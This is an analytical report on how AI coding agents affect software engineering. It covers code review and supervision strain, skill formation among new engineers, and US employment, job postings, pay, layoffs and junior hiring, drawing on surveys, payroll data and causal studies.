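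Descriptions of changes gave reviewers the context they needed more often than before, and 78 percent of respondents who had used AI for reviewing thought it had made their reviews better. But developers who used AI to review had no less trouble keeping up than those who did not. This may be because developers with the longest review queues are the most likely to use AI.

Reviewers also seem to relax as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews that 400 people gave agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between people's first reviews and their latest. Over the same months, approval of human-written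 changes in these projects fell.

Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers became more approving out of habit more than earned trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers would have less to say about better code too, and the agents improved during 2025. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to plant known faults in agents' changes and count how many the reviewers catch.

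Other evidence is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects review fewer of agents' pull requests than of people's, but that the gap is narrowing. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, only 48 percent of developers said they always verify AI-written code before committing it.

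### Why supervising is tiring

Willison says he can run four agents on four problems at once, and by 11 in the morning he is "wiped out for the day". He finds using agents well takes all of his 25 years of experience. He has also met many people who lose sleep because they stay up to give their agents more work or wake at four in the morning to check on them.

Programming by hand includes pauses, such as waiting for a slow program to run, and routine stretches that need little thought. An engineer supervising several agents fills each pause with a decision about another task. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, also describes the strain of keeping several problems in mind without knowing which agent is making a mistake unnoticed. Willison says interruptions disrupt him less now, because he no longer needs hours of unbroken concentration to write code. But some of the engineers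 Newman and colleagues interviewed said they had to switch between problems more often.

These accounts come from enthusiasts, but the survey results are consistent with them. Fifty-six percent of respondents felt more drained by review than before AI-assisted coding, and 24 percent disagreed. Only about 9 percent of the people invited took part, and tired reviewers may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the span in the table is probably too high for engineers to sustain for months. In *Compressed Cognition*, Tornhill recommends making each agent's task small enough for the reviewer to hold in mind. He also avoids working on several things in parallel, which gives up some of the speed that firms buy agents for.

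### Learning to supervise

To reject an invoice date fix that assumes a constant four-hour offset, a reviewer has to know that New York changes its clocks. Engineers have usually picked up such knowledge by doing tickets and having experienced colleagues correct their work. If agents do the tickets, new engineers may never learn enough to supervise that work.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised trial they ran for Anthropic. The 52 programmers in it used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio, without AI, that tested whether they understood its ideas, could read code that uses it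 and could find errors in that code.

Participants who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those who had not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. People without AI made more mistakes while working, and Anthropic thinks fixing those mistakes taught them how the library fails.

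The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
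| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used the assistant to understand the library scored about as well as those without it, or better. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked more questions.

The trial tested what people remembered minutes after two short tasks, so it does not show what they would know after a year in a job. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and answered questions in a side panel. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because people using them spend less time working out what to ask, which is plausible but was not tested.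 The trial's result deserves some weight because it runs against the interest of Anthropic, which sells coding agents.

The longer-term evidence is only correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose records suggested that AI was replacing practice improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had qualified for elite competitions, perhaps because people who let AI do their practice rarely qualify.

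Engineers are also losing code review as a way of learning at work. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 percent of developers said that reviewing felt less like mentoring than it used to, and 19 percent disagreed. One reviewer felt he was merely passing comments to the code author's AI model.

A firm could have new engineers keep doing some tickets by hand as training. At the median developer's $94 an hour, a four-hour ticket costs $376 by hand and about $193 with an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time. If a new engineer did one such ticket by hand every week for 50 weeks, the firm would spend about $9,000 more, which is less than 5 percent of her annual cost. A slower beginner would cost more, but the larger obstacle is probably that a trained engineer can leave for a competitor, which then benefits from training it didn't pay for.

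### Who supervises, and what it pays

Senior engineers are the obvious candidates to supervise agents. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter on the software industry, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2025) that running several agents comes naturally to senior engineers and team leads, who already oversee parallel work and do their own between interruptions. Willison also reports a theory from engineering vice-presidents at a meeting held by the consultancy ThoughtWorks. They thought AI amplifies experienced engineers' skills and helps new engineers settle in, which leaves mid-career engineers worst placed. This is only a theory, and the evidence on learning suggests that new engineers are also at risk.

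Managers are returning to coding. At the company He and colleagues studied, using AI raised managers' pull requests by about 86 percent and engineers' by 27 to 42 percent, depending on rank. But the comparison included only 42 managers, and many had written little code before, so their large percentage increase may mean only a few extra pull requests a month.

Product managers could supervise some routine tickets. The product manager who specified the invoice date could also hand the ticket to an agent and check the result on a sample invoice. She would catch a wrong date but probably not the effect on credit notes. Willison doubts that most people could even hand a ticket to an agent, because his own conversations with agents would mean nothing to them. Firms can widen the range of tickets that non-engineers can supervise by investing in automated tests, but engineers have to build those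 tests.

None of these studies measures what supervisors earn, but the ticket costs imply an upper limit. With an agent, the $640 ticket takes an engineer only 1.95 hours, so after paying for tokens the firm would break even if she cost $323 an hour instead of $160. The firm will pay her more than before only if she could earn more elsewhere, which depends on how many people can do the job.

In an essay shared by Willison (2026), Yegge describes the pessimistic case, in which an engineer who uses AI to do ten times the work in her usual eight hours gives all of the gain to her employer and goes home exhausted. Some employers already require skill with AI. He and colleagues report that Shopify expects every employee to use it effectively and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Engineers who can spot faults that the tests and reviewing agents missed have a better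 case for higher pay, particularly if fewer people are learning to do it. But if product managers and support staff can supervise an agent's work on a ticket just as well, the firm has no reason to pay an engineer's salary for it.

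## Employment, vacancies, pay and layoffs in software

A firm that needs fewer engineers usually starts by leaving posts empty, because dismissing people means paying severance, hurting morale and losing knowledge of its own programs. If agents reduce the demand for engineers, hiring should fall first, then employment growth should slow, and layoffs may come last or never. US figures up to 2026 show a weak market for engineers, but vacancies fell most steeply before agents could finish a ticket, and several other causes were also at work.

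### How many people write software

Crane and Soto counted coders in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that the US government also uses to estimate unemployment. They included every occupation for which O*NET rates the importance of programming above about 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 5. The group contains roughly 5.7 million people, or 3.7 percent of US workers. Software developers are its largest occupation, and it also includes network administrators, web developers, statistical assistants and some physical scientists.

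The number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and by about 1 percent a year afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, such as software publishing and contract programming, growth fell from 6.1 percent a year to about zero. In all other industries it fell from 3.9 to 1.9 percent.

Part of the slowdown could come from the industries themselves. If software companies lose customers, they need fewer engineers, but also fewer accountants and sales staff. To separate the two, Crane and Soto estimated how fast the number of coders would have grown if it had kept pace with the number of their colleagues:

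expected growth in coders = sum over industries of (share of coders who work in the industry × growth of the industry's other staff)

Suppose that 80 of every 100 coders work in software companies and 20 in banks. If software companies cut their other staff by 5 percent and banks increase theirs by 2 percent, the expected fall in the number of coders is 3.6 percent. If the number actually falls by 6 percent, the remaining 2.4 points must come from something that affects coders more than their colleagues.

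This control explains little of the slowdown: coders' annual employment growth fell by 3.9 percentage points after ChatGPT without it and by 3.2 points with it. Over three years, a shortfall of 3 percent a year comes to about 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated that many, partly because many of these people would have found good jobs in other occupations.

They also tried the method on older cases. The number of US bank tellers stayed flat from about 1980, but it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank staff. The method correctly shows that cash machines took over tellers' work. But cash machines also made branches cheaper to open, which helped banks grow, and the method treats that growth as unrelated to the machines. In the same way, if agents made software cheaper and software companies expanded, the control would count the expansion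 as an industry trend. Coders would appear to be falling behind even if AI had increased their total number. The 3 percent is therefore an estimate of how far coders have fallen behind their colleagues, and does not measure how many coding jobs AI has added or removed overall.

The estimate holds up when Crane and Soto leave out the pandemic, the years 2022 and 2023, software developers, or the whole contract-programming industry. Occupations with little exposure to AI showed no consistent change of this kind. But when Crane and Soto made the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half the results lost statistical significance, though nearly all still pointed to a slowdown. The timing is also unclear. The gap between coders and their colleagues widened noticeably only in mid-2024, but a formal test for breaks in the trend found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release.

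Payroll figures suggest another weakness in the control. In the household survey, the control attributes about 2.7 points of coders' 6.2-point slowdown in coder-heavy industries to the industries themselves. But in a much larger survey of employers, total employment in those industries went from growing 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic to shrinking 1 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, a slowdown of 4.8 points. Some of that slowdown is the coders' own, since the employers' figures include them. Even so, the industries' troubles may explain more of the coders' slowdown than the control allows, which would leave less for AI to explain.

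### Developers and programmers in the official counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the number of employed software developers at 1,687,890 in May 2025, and the number of computer programmers at 92,230. On the wider count used in the Bureau's projections, which includes the self-employed, the number of developers rose 1.4 percent, from 1,693,800 in 2024 to 1,717,800 in 2025. That is close to the recent growth that Crane and Soto found for all coders. The number of programmers fell from 139,400 in 2023 to 121,200 in 2024, although some of them may only have changed job title.

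These counts are slow to reflect changes in employment. The May 2025 figures combine six rounds of questionnaires, the first from November 2022. Five of the six rounds took place before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, so the figures mostly describe how firms staffed their teams before coding agents were in common use.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. It expects the number of programmers to fall by 7.3 percent, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which reproduces the Bureau's tables. A year earlier, the Bureau had expected the number of developers to grow by 16 percent by 2034, to 1,961,400, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. Its latest projection for 2035 is 1,892,600, about 69,000 lower.

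These projections give only limited support to optimism about engineers' jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics states in *Employment Projections* (2026) that they assume technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau has no data on how much AI will raise productivity in each industry, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. The projections therefore settle by assumption much of the dispute over whether agents will replace engineers.

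### Vacancies since 2020

The job site Indeed reports a recovery in job advertisements for engineers, while TrueUp, which tracks openings at technology companies, reports a standstill.

| Measure | Coverage | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software postings on Indeed | United States, all industries | February 2025 to mid-2026 | Up almost 15% |
| Software postings on Indeed | United States, all industries | February 2020 to June 2026 | Down 27.5% |
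| Engineering openings, TrueUp | Worldwide, over 9,000 technology companies | During 2024 | Up 29% |
| Engineering openings, TrueUp | Worldwide, over 9,000 technology companies | During 2025 | Up 15% |
| Engineering openings, TrueUp | Worldwide, over 9,000 technology companies | Past year, as of November 2026 | Up 2.5% |

Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, points out that the recovery in software postings began when Claude Code came out, and that postings for all jobs fell by 7 percent over the same period. The recovery started from a very low level, since software postings had fallen by more than half over 2022 and 2023. On an index where February 2020 is 100, software postings stood at about 63 in February 2025 and 72.5 in June 2026. They would have to rise another 38 percent to return to their February 2020 level, while postings for all jobs are already back at theirs.

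Much of the disagreement comes from the dates. TrueUp's openings grew by 15 percent in 2025, when most of Indeed's rise took place. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* puts the Indeed index at 71 by the end of February 2026, so it gained about eight points in the first year and only one or two in the months after. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that technology companies had fewer engineering openings in November than in March. Both sources thus fit a recovery in 2025 that slowed in 2026. Indeed's figures also include banks, hospitals and manufacturers, which may have kept recruiting when technology companies did not.

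A recovery that coincides with coding agents is weak evidence that agents caused it. Indeed's Hiring Lab compared occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the most exposed occupations, but during the last year of that period they rose most in those same occupations. Some of that rise may be ordinary recovery in the occupations where postings had fallen furthest. The reversal is also consistent with the warning in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a high exposure score is not a forecast that jobs will disappear.

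Since the start of 2023, openings for product managers have grown by 56 percent at the companies TrueUp tracks, compared with 43 percent for engineers. One would expect this if agents made code less expensive to produce and left firms short of people to decide what to build. But agents had not yet spread during the first two years, which make up much of the period, so other explanations are possible.

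### The seniority of advertised jobs

Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and concluded that demand is growing mainly for experienced people who can work with AI. But a separate Indeed Hiring Lab analysis found that 69.3 percent of all software postings were senior in the first quarter of 2026. If both analyses classified jobs in the same way, the new postings were hardly more senior than the old ones, which weakens that conclusion.

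The shift towards senior engineers has been slower and began earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology postings rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by little more than one. Entry-level jobs made up only 4.5 percent of software postings in early 2026, so they had little share left to lose. An algorithm classifies jobs by the duties and training listed in the advertisement, and senior roles typically require five or more years of experience. If employers ask for more experience than they end up accepting, postings would make the market look more senior than it is. Payroll records by age are a better measure of whom firms employ.

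Jobs with AI in the title, a group that overlaps with the senior roles, accounted for 37 percent of the increase in postings. AI companies employ few coders. Crane and Soto estimated in March that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had fewer than 15,000 staff, and that even six times as many people would be less than 2 percent of US coders. But building and installing AI systems can account for a large part of a small increase, because firms throughout the economy are doing it. Some of these jobs may also be ordinary engineering jobs with a fashionable title.

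### Why openings rose while hires fell

US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, according to Live Data Technologies, which tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals. That is less than half of the 239,000 they hired in 2022, the peak year. Hiring has fallen every year since then.

Rachitsky combines the two sets of data and finds that engineering openings have risen by 44 percent since January 2024 while hires have fallen by 17 percent. There are now about 1.7 times as many openings per hire as there were then, so if every opening ended in a hire, the average job would stay open about 1.7 times as long. Rachitsky takes this as a sign that good engineers have become harder to recruit.

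Other explanations fit equally well. TrueUp counts openings worldwide and Live Data counts only American hires, so companies may be advertising more jobs abroad. An employer unsure how many engineers it will need may also leave an advertisement up for months, turn down candidates it would have hired in 2021, and then withdraw the job. Hires are better evidence of how many engineers firms want, because a hire commits the firm to a salary, while an advertisement costs almost nothing to keep online.

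Hiring can halve without any fall in employment, because most hires replace people who have left. For example, a firm with 100 engineers that loses 14 and hires 19 in a good year ends it with 105. In a slow market, fewer people leave their jobs. If the firm loses only eight engineers and hires nine, it ends the year with 101, although it has hired fewer than half as many people. These growth rates, 5 and 1 percent, are close to those Crane and Soto found for coders before and after ChatGPT. Engineers who have jobs may hardly notice the difference, but those looking for work find about half as many openings.

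The hiring figures end in April 2026, so they do not cover the most capable agents. However, more recent data show that openings for recruiters at technology companies have nearly quadrupled since mid-2023, which Rachitsky thinks may come before a new rise in engineering hires.

### What has happened to pay

Developers' pay has kept rising, but more slowly than other people's. The table compares the official medians for May 2023 and May 2025.

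| Occupation | May 2023 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and testers | $130,160 | $134,040 | +3.0% |
| Computer programmers | $99,700 | $100,390 | +0.7% |
| All computer occupations | $104,420 | $109,470 | +4.8% |
| All occupations | $48,060 | $50,980 | +6.1% |

Consumer prices rose by nearly 6 percent over the same two years, so the typical developer's salary bought slightly less in 2025 than in 2023. Lemire (2026) reports in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that the average US developer earned about $148,000 in 2025, slightly more than in 2021, and that developers made up a larger share of the population than four years earlier. Crane and Soto also looked for a change in coders' wages in 2022 and found none.

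Stable pay with fewer hires could mean that firms value their current engineers about as much as before and have only stopped adding more. It could also mean that pay adjusts slowly. Employers rarely cut the salaries of people they want to keep, so when demand falls, they hire less and give smaller raises. The figures above would fit a mild version of this pattern.

Average pay can also rise because the lowest-paid people are missing. A firm with 20 junior engineers at $90,000 and 80 experienced ones at $150,000 has an average salary of $138,000. If ten juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises almost 4 percent, to about $143,300, without a raise for anyone. A fall in junior hiring could therefore hide a fall in what firms will pay for each kind of engineer.

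The official wage figures also don't capture cuts in share grants. A big technology company can spend less on its engineers by granting them fewer shares while leaving salaries unchanged, so a fall in total pay like Meta's in 2025 might barely show in the table.

### Causes other than AI

Employment at software publishers grew by about 9 percent a year before 2020, by over 10 percent a year from then until October 2022, and hardly at all after that. As people returned to shops, restaurants and offices after the pandemic, some of the spending that had moved online moved back, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta in 2022. Crane and Soto compared the growth of coder-heavy industries from 2020 to July 2025 with that of other industries that had grown as fast before the pandemic. The coder-heavy industries were exactly where their earlier growth would have put them, which is consistent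 with the boom and the correction cancelling out. Each further year of slow growth makes a correction a weaker explanation, because a correction should eventually end.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022. Hiring engineers to build a new product is an investment, since the firm pays them now and earns the money back over years. Suppose a product costs $1 million in salaries and will bring in $1.3 million in five years. At an interest rate of 2 percent, that future income is worth about $1.18 million today, so the firm should hire the engineers. At 6 percent it is worth about $970,000, which is less than the salaries, so the firm should not hire them.

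From 2022, a law passed in 2017 also required US firms to spread the deduction for domestic research spending, which usually includes developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once. A young company that took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers could therefore owe tax despite making no profit. Crane and Soto cite one study in which the change reduced research spending and another, with more firms and more years, in which firms' own research did not fall. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. Indeed's software postings had already been rising for several months, so the restored deduction cannot have started the recovery.

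The industry control is meant to remove such influences, but it works only if a troubled company cuts all its occupations in proportion. The tax change raised the cost of employing developers but not sales staff. High interest rates may also affect engineers most, because a company can postpone new products more easily than it can stop selling and supporting existing ones. Some of the 3 percent that Crane and Soto attribute to causes specific to coders could come from the tax change and high interest rates, although the estimate is about as large in industries with few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less.

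Agents that could finish tickets appeared in 2025, so they cannot explain the collapse in vacancies in 2022 and 2023, when engineers had only chatbots and autocomplete. AI is a more plausible cause of the gap that opened between coders and their colleagues in mid-2024. Employers may also have acted before the tools were ready. Crane and Soto point out that because hiring and dismissing people is expensive, a firm that expects AI to do some of its engineers' work soon has a reason to freeze hiring now.

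### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

In 2026, some software companies cited AI as a reason for their layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such explanations are largely for show, and compare three well-known cases with what came out about them.

Block, which makes the payment app Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would cut 4,000 jobs, about 40 percent of its workforce. Jack Dorsey, its founder, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" in smaller teams, and cited improvements in AI models in late 2025. Later reporting found that Block had more than tripled its staff in the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone and that she had seen very limited productivity gains. She turned down a 75 percent raise that Block offered to keep her.

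For Block to produce as much as before with 40 percent fewer people, each remaining employee would have to produce 67 percent more. The Microsoft engineers who took up command-line agents early in 2026 merged 24 percent more changes. Other studies have found larger gains among engineers, but Block's cuts covered the whole company. On this evidence, AI alone could hardly have justified the cuts unless Block had also decided to do less.

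Snap, the owner of Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it wrote 65 percent of the company's new code. But Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor had just campaigned for lower costs. About 150 of the cuts were in the augmented-reality division and affected a variety of roles. Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected cuts made possible by AI to fall on programmers and similar staff across the company.

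In the third case, by contrast, the company denied that AI was the cause. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the press connected the two. Its chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management and jobs that mainly coordinated other people's work.

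Narayanan and Kapoor report the same pattern in every such story about software engineers that they examined. Surveys suggest that it is widespread. In one, 59 percent of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than financial trouble. In another, by the Harvard Business Review, 21 percent of more than 1,000 executives said they had made large cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, and a further 39 percent small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts after putting AI to use.

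New York's layoff filings offer a check on companies' public statements about AI. Since March 2025, employers that must notify the state of a mass layoff have been able to tick a box to say that AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso. Its 46 affected workers were about 0.2 percent of the roughly 25,000 in the state's filings over the period. The true share may be higher, since employers that tick the box can face awkward questions from regulators and staff that they would not face after a remark to investors. Employers also have a reason to exaggerate the role of AI to investors.

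### Cuts in which AI may have played a real part

A company's financial trouble does not rule out a role for AI in its layoffs. Snap's investors may have decided that it had to cut about 1,000 people, while its coding tools may have influenced which jobs it could do without. Dorsey's reference to better models in late 2025 also has some support, because the output of early Claude Code users rose sharply after a stronger model came out that November. The employees who disputed his account knew their own teams well, but they also had reasons to be angry with the company.

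The 2 percent of executives who made large job cuts after putting AI to use represent about 20 organisations in the survey. Cuts made in anticipation of AI were far more common, and they are also an effect of AI, or at least of what employers believe about it. People lost those jobs whether or not an agent could do the work. Employers who cut in anticipation should have to hire again only if agents fall short of their expectations, so their recruitment over the next few years will show which of them judged correctly.

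Salesforce is one of the clearer cases of agents taking over work, though in customer support rather than software development. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling many of the conversations. Salesforce said it had stopped replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of employees to other work. The company sells these agents, so it had a reason to present the change as a success. Support requests are easier to hand to agents than changes to a program, because a wrong answer to one customer does not break the product for the rest.

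No software company seems to have published a comparable record of how many tickets its agents closed and how many engineering posts it cut as a result. Layoffs may also be the wrong thing to measure. According to research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, AI affects employment through slower hiring rather than dismissals, and a firm that dismisses engineers also loses the people who know how to direct its agents. Uber, for example, said in 2026 that it was slowing its hiring to offset what it spends on AI. Slower hiring doesn't appear in layoff counts, but within a few years it has the same effect on the number of engineers.

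## Which engineers firms stop hiring

Slower hiring mainly affects applicants, but total employment and job advertisements reveal little about who they are. In 2026, two research teams studied this question. One tracked large companies' hires on professional networking sites, and the other used payroll records. Both found that firms had cut back mainly on people early in their careers.

### A natural experiment with contract dates

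Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub when GitHub launched the enterprise version of its Copilot assistant in January 2023. These firms employ 45 million people, including about 38 percent of the US programming workforce. The study followed each firm from January 2021 to June 2025, using data on hires, departures and headcount that Revelio Labs compiles from public profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. Raymond works at MIT and Dillon at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

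The pandemic boom distorts a simple comparison between firms that bought Copilot and firms that did not, because the buyers had hired faster in 2021. After ChatGPT came out, the buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10 percent relative to the other firms because it had further to fall. Their technical headcount still rose by 6.7 percent relative to the others because most of the people they had taken on stayed. Without the boom as an explanation, the fall in hiring would suggest that AI reduces jobs, and the rise in headcount would suggest the opposite.

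Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates on which GitHub and its customers review their contracts. Legal, security and purchasing staff at large firms must approve new software, and a scheduled review already brings them together. GitHub had set the dates before it launched enterprise Copilot, so whether a firm's review fell in February or October 2023 should have been unrelated to how many engineers it planned to hire. Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales staff tend to sign the biggest accounts early in the year, but allowing for size and industry barely changed the results.

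A year after its review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than it would have been without the review. Technical hiring at reviewed firms was 7.6 percent lower that month than at firms still waiting for a review.

### From 7.6 percent to 29 percent

The 7.6 percent fall in hiring understates Copilot's effect on the firms that bought it only because they had a review. Many firms would have bought it without a review, and others had a review and still did not buy it. If a review affects hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot, the whole fall must come from the minority that adopted because of the review.

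Suppose 1,000 firms each hire ten technical workers a quarter. Reviews lead 200 of them to adopt Copilot, and total hiring falls by 7 percent, from 10,000 to 9,300. The 200 firms would have hired 2,000 people, so the shortfall of 700 means they cut hiring by 35 percent.

Raymond and Dillon make the same calculation with logarithms, which are better suited to proportional changes. Their headline estimate uses quarterly data:

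1. Four quarters after a review, the logarithm of technical hiring was 0.073 lower, which is a fall of 7 percent.
2. The review had raised the share of firms using Copilot by 21.5 percentage points.
3. Dividing −0.073 by 0.215 gives −0.340.
4. A change of −0.340 in the logarithm is a fall of 29 percent.

The monthly figure of 7.6 percent gives about 34 percent by the same method.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 29 percent runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The monthly fall of 7.6 percent is statistically significant, so the evidence that Copilot reduced hiring is stronger than the evidence on the size of the reduction.

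The estimate would also be wrong if contract reviews coincided with something else that cuts hiring, such as annual budgeting. Raymond and Dillon found that firms hired no fewer accountants after a review, which counts against a general hiring freeze. They also reran the analysis as if each review had taken place a year earlier, before firms could buy the enterprise version, and found no significant effect on hiring.

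That check is limited because it covers only two quarters after the pretended review, while the actual fall in hiring is largest in the third and fourth. At two quarters, hiring of technical staff as a whole was 3 percent lower after the pretended reviews and 5 percent lower after the real ones, although both figures could be due to chance. The pretended reviews had almost no effect on hiring of junior software engineers, so the finding about juniors is better supported than the finding about all technical staff.

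### Fewer juniors in the jobs with the most coding

Copilot did not detectably increase departures. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6 percent cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2 percent of its technical staff. Firms also advertised about 14 percent fewer technical jobs after a review, though this estimate is imprecise, and their advertisements stayed up no longer than before. These firms seem to have hired less because they wanted fewer people, whereas Rachitsky suggested that hires have lagged behind openings because good engineers are hard to find.

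To see which jobs lost hires, Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate, from descriptions of technical jobs, how much of each job consisted of writing, testing and correcting code. Coding made up 47 percent of software engineers' duties, 36 percent of application developers' and 7 percent of systems engineers'. Hiring fell among juniors in the roles with the most coding. It did not fall more in roles with more coding overall, or among juniors in general.

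| Hires | Estimated effect of adopting Copilot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Experienced hiring appears to have held roughly steady, but the intervals are so wide that it could have halved or risen by half. The gap between juniors and seniors is clearer. A year after a review, the ratio of junior to experienced hires had fallen by 15.5 percent in the code-heavy roles relative to the others. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cut the share of junior technical hires who start in a code-heavy role from 72 to 52 percent.

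Firms also became more selective about experienced software engineers. New hires had about 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hires from outside the company fell by about 13 percent, while internal moves into these jobs did not change significantly. Experienced engineers may therefore find it harder to move to another company, even if their current jobs are safe.

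During the study, Copilot was an assistant, not an agent, so a person still wrote each change. Agents that complete whole tickets could reduce junior hiring further and begin to affect experienced engineers. Raymond and Dillon also cannot tell whether firms were responding to gains they had seen or gains they expected.

Hiring may not fall by the same amount across the market as it does at these firms. A graduate turned down by a large bank may find a job at a smaller company, which would make the overall fall smaller. If firms with Copilot win customers from their rivals, the rivals may cut hiring too, which would make the overall fall larger.

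Between 2022 and 2024, the average firm's technical hiring fell from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 percent of that fall to Copilot. The 51 percent figure assumes that every adopter cut hiring as sharply as the firms that adopted because of a review. Even then, about half of the fall would come from other causes, such as higher interest rates.

### Young workers on American payrolls

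In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026, which includes more than a year of coding agents. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could help with and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed groups therefore have about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

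The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for young workers elsewhere, so the gap between the two groups comes from hiring, as in Raymond and Dillon's study. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in US government employment records. Hires of 22- to 24-year-olds fell in the most exposed industries after ChatGPT came out, and this drop in hiring was the main reason their employment fell.

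The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. A slump in the technology industry therefore cannot explain it. The 19 percent figure covers other occupations too, so it isn't an estimate for software engineers.

The most direct evidence on developers comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly series, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). According to the July edition, employment since late 2022 has fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. This would be consistent with slow growth in total developer employment, as in the official counts, and a rising average age.

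### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their figures as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They give three reasons for caution.

Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything that harmed young graduates in general would look like an effect of AI. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. If poorer schooling during the pandemic held these graduates back, 9 points is the better estimate. But if AI replaces mainly the skills universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the true figure is closer to 18.

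The exposed occupations were also on a different path from the least exposed before ChatGPT, gaining about 13 points on them during the pandemic and losing that gain by late 2022. They then fell about 17 points below their old position, which the reversal of the pandemic gain would not explain. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier part mainly to causes other than AI. The gap Crane and Soto found between coders and their colleagues also opened in mid-2024.

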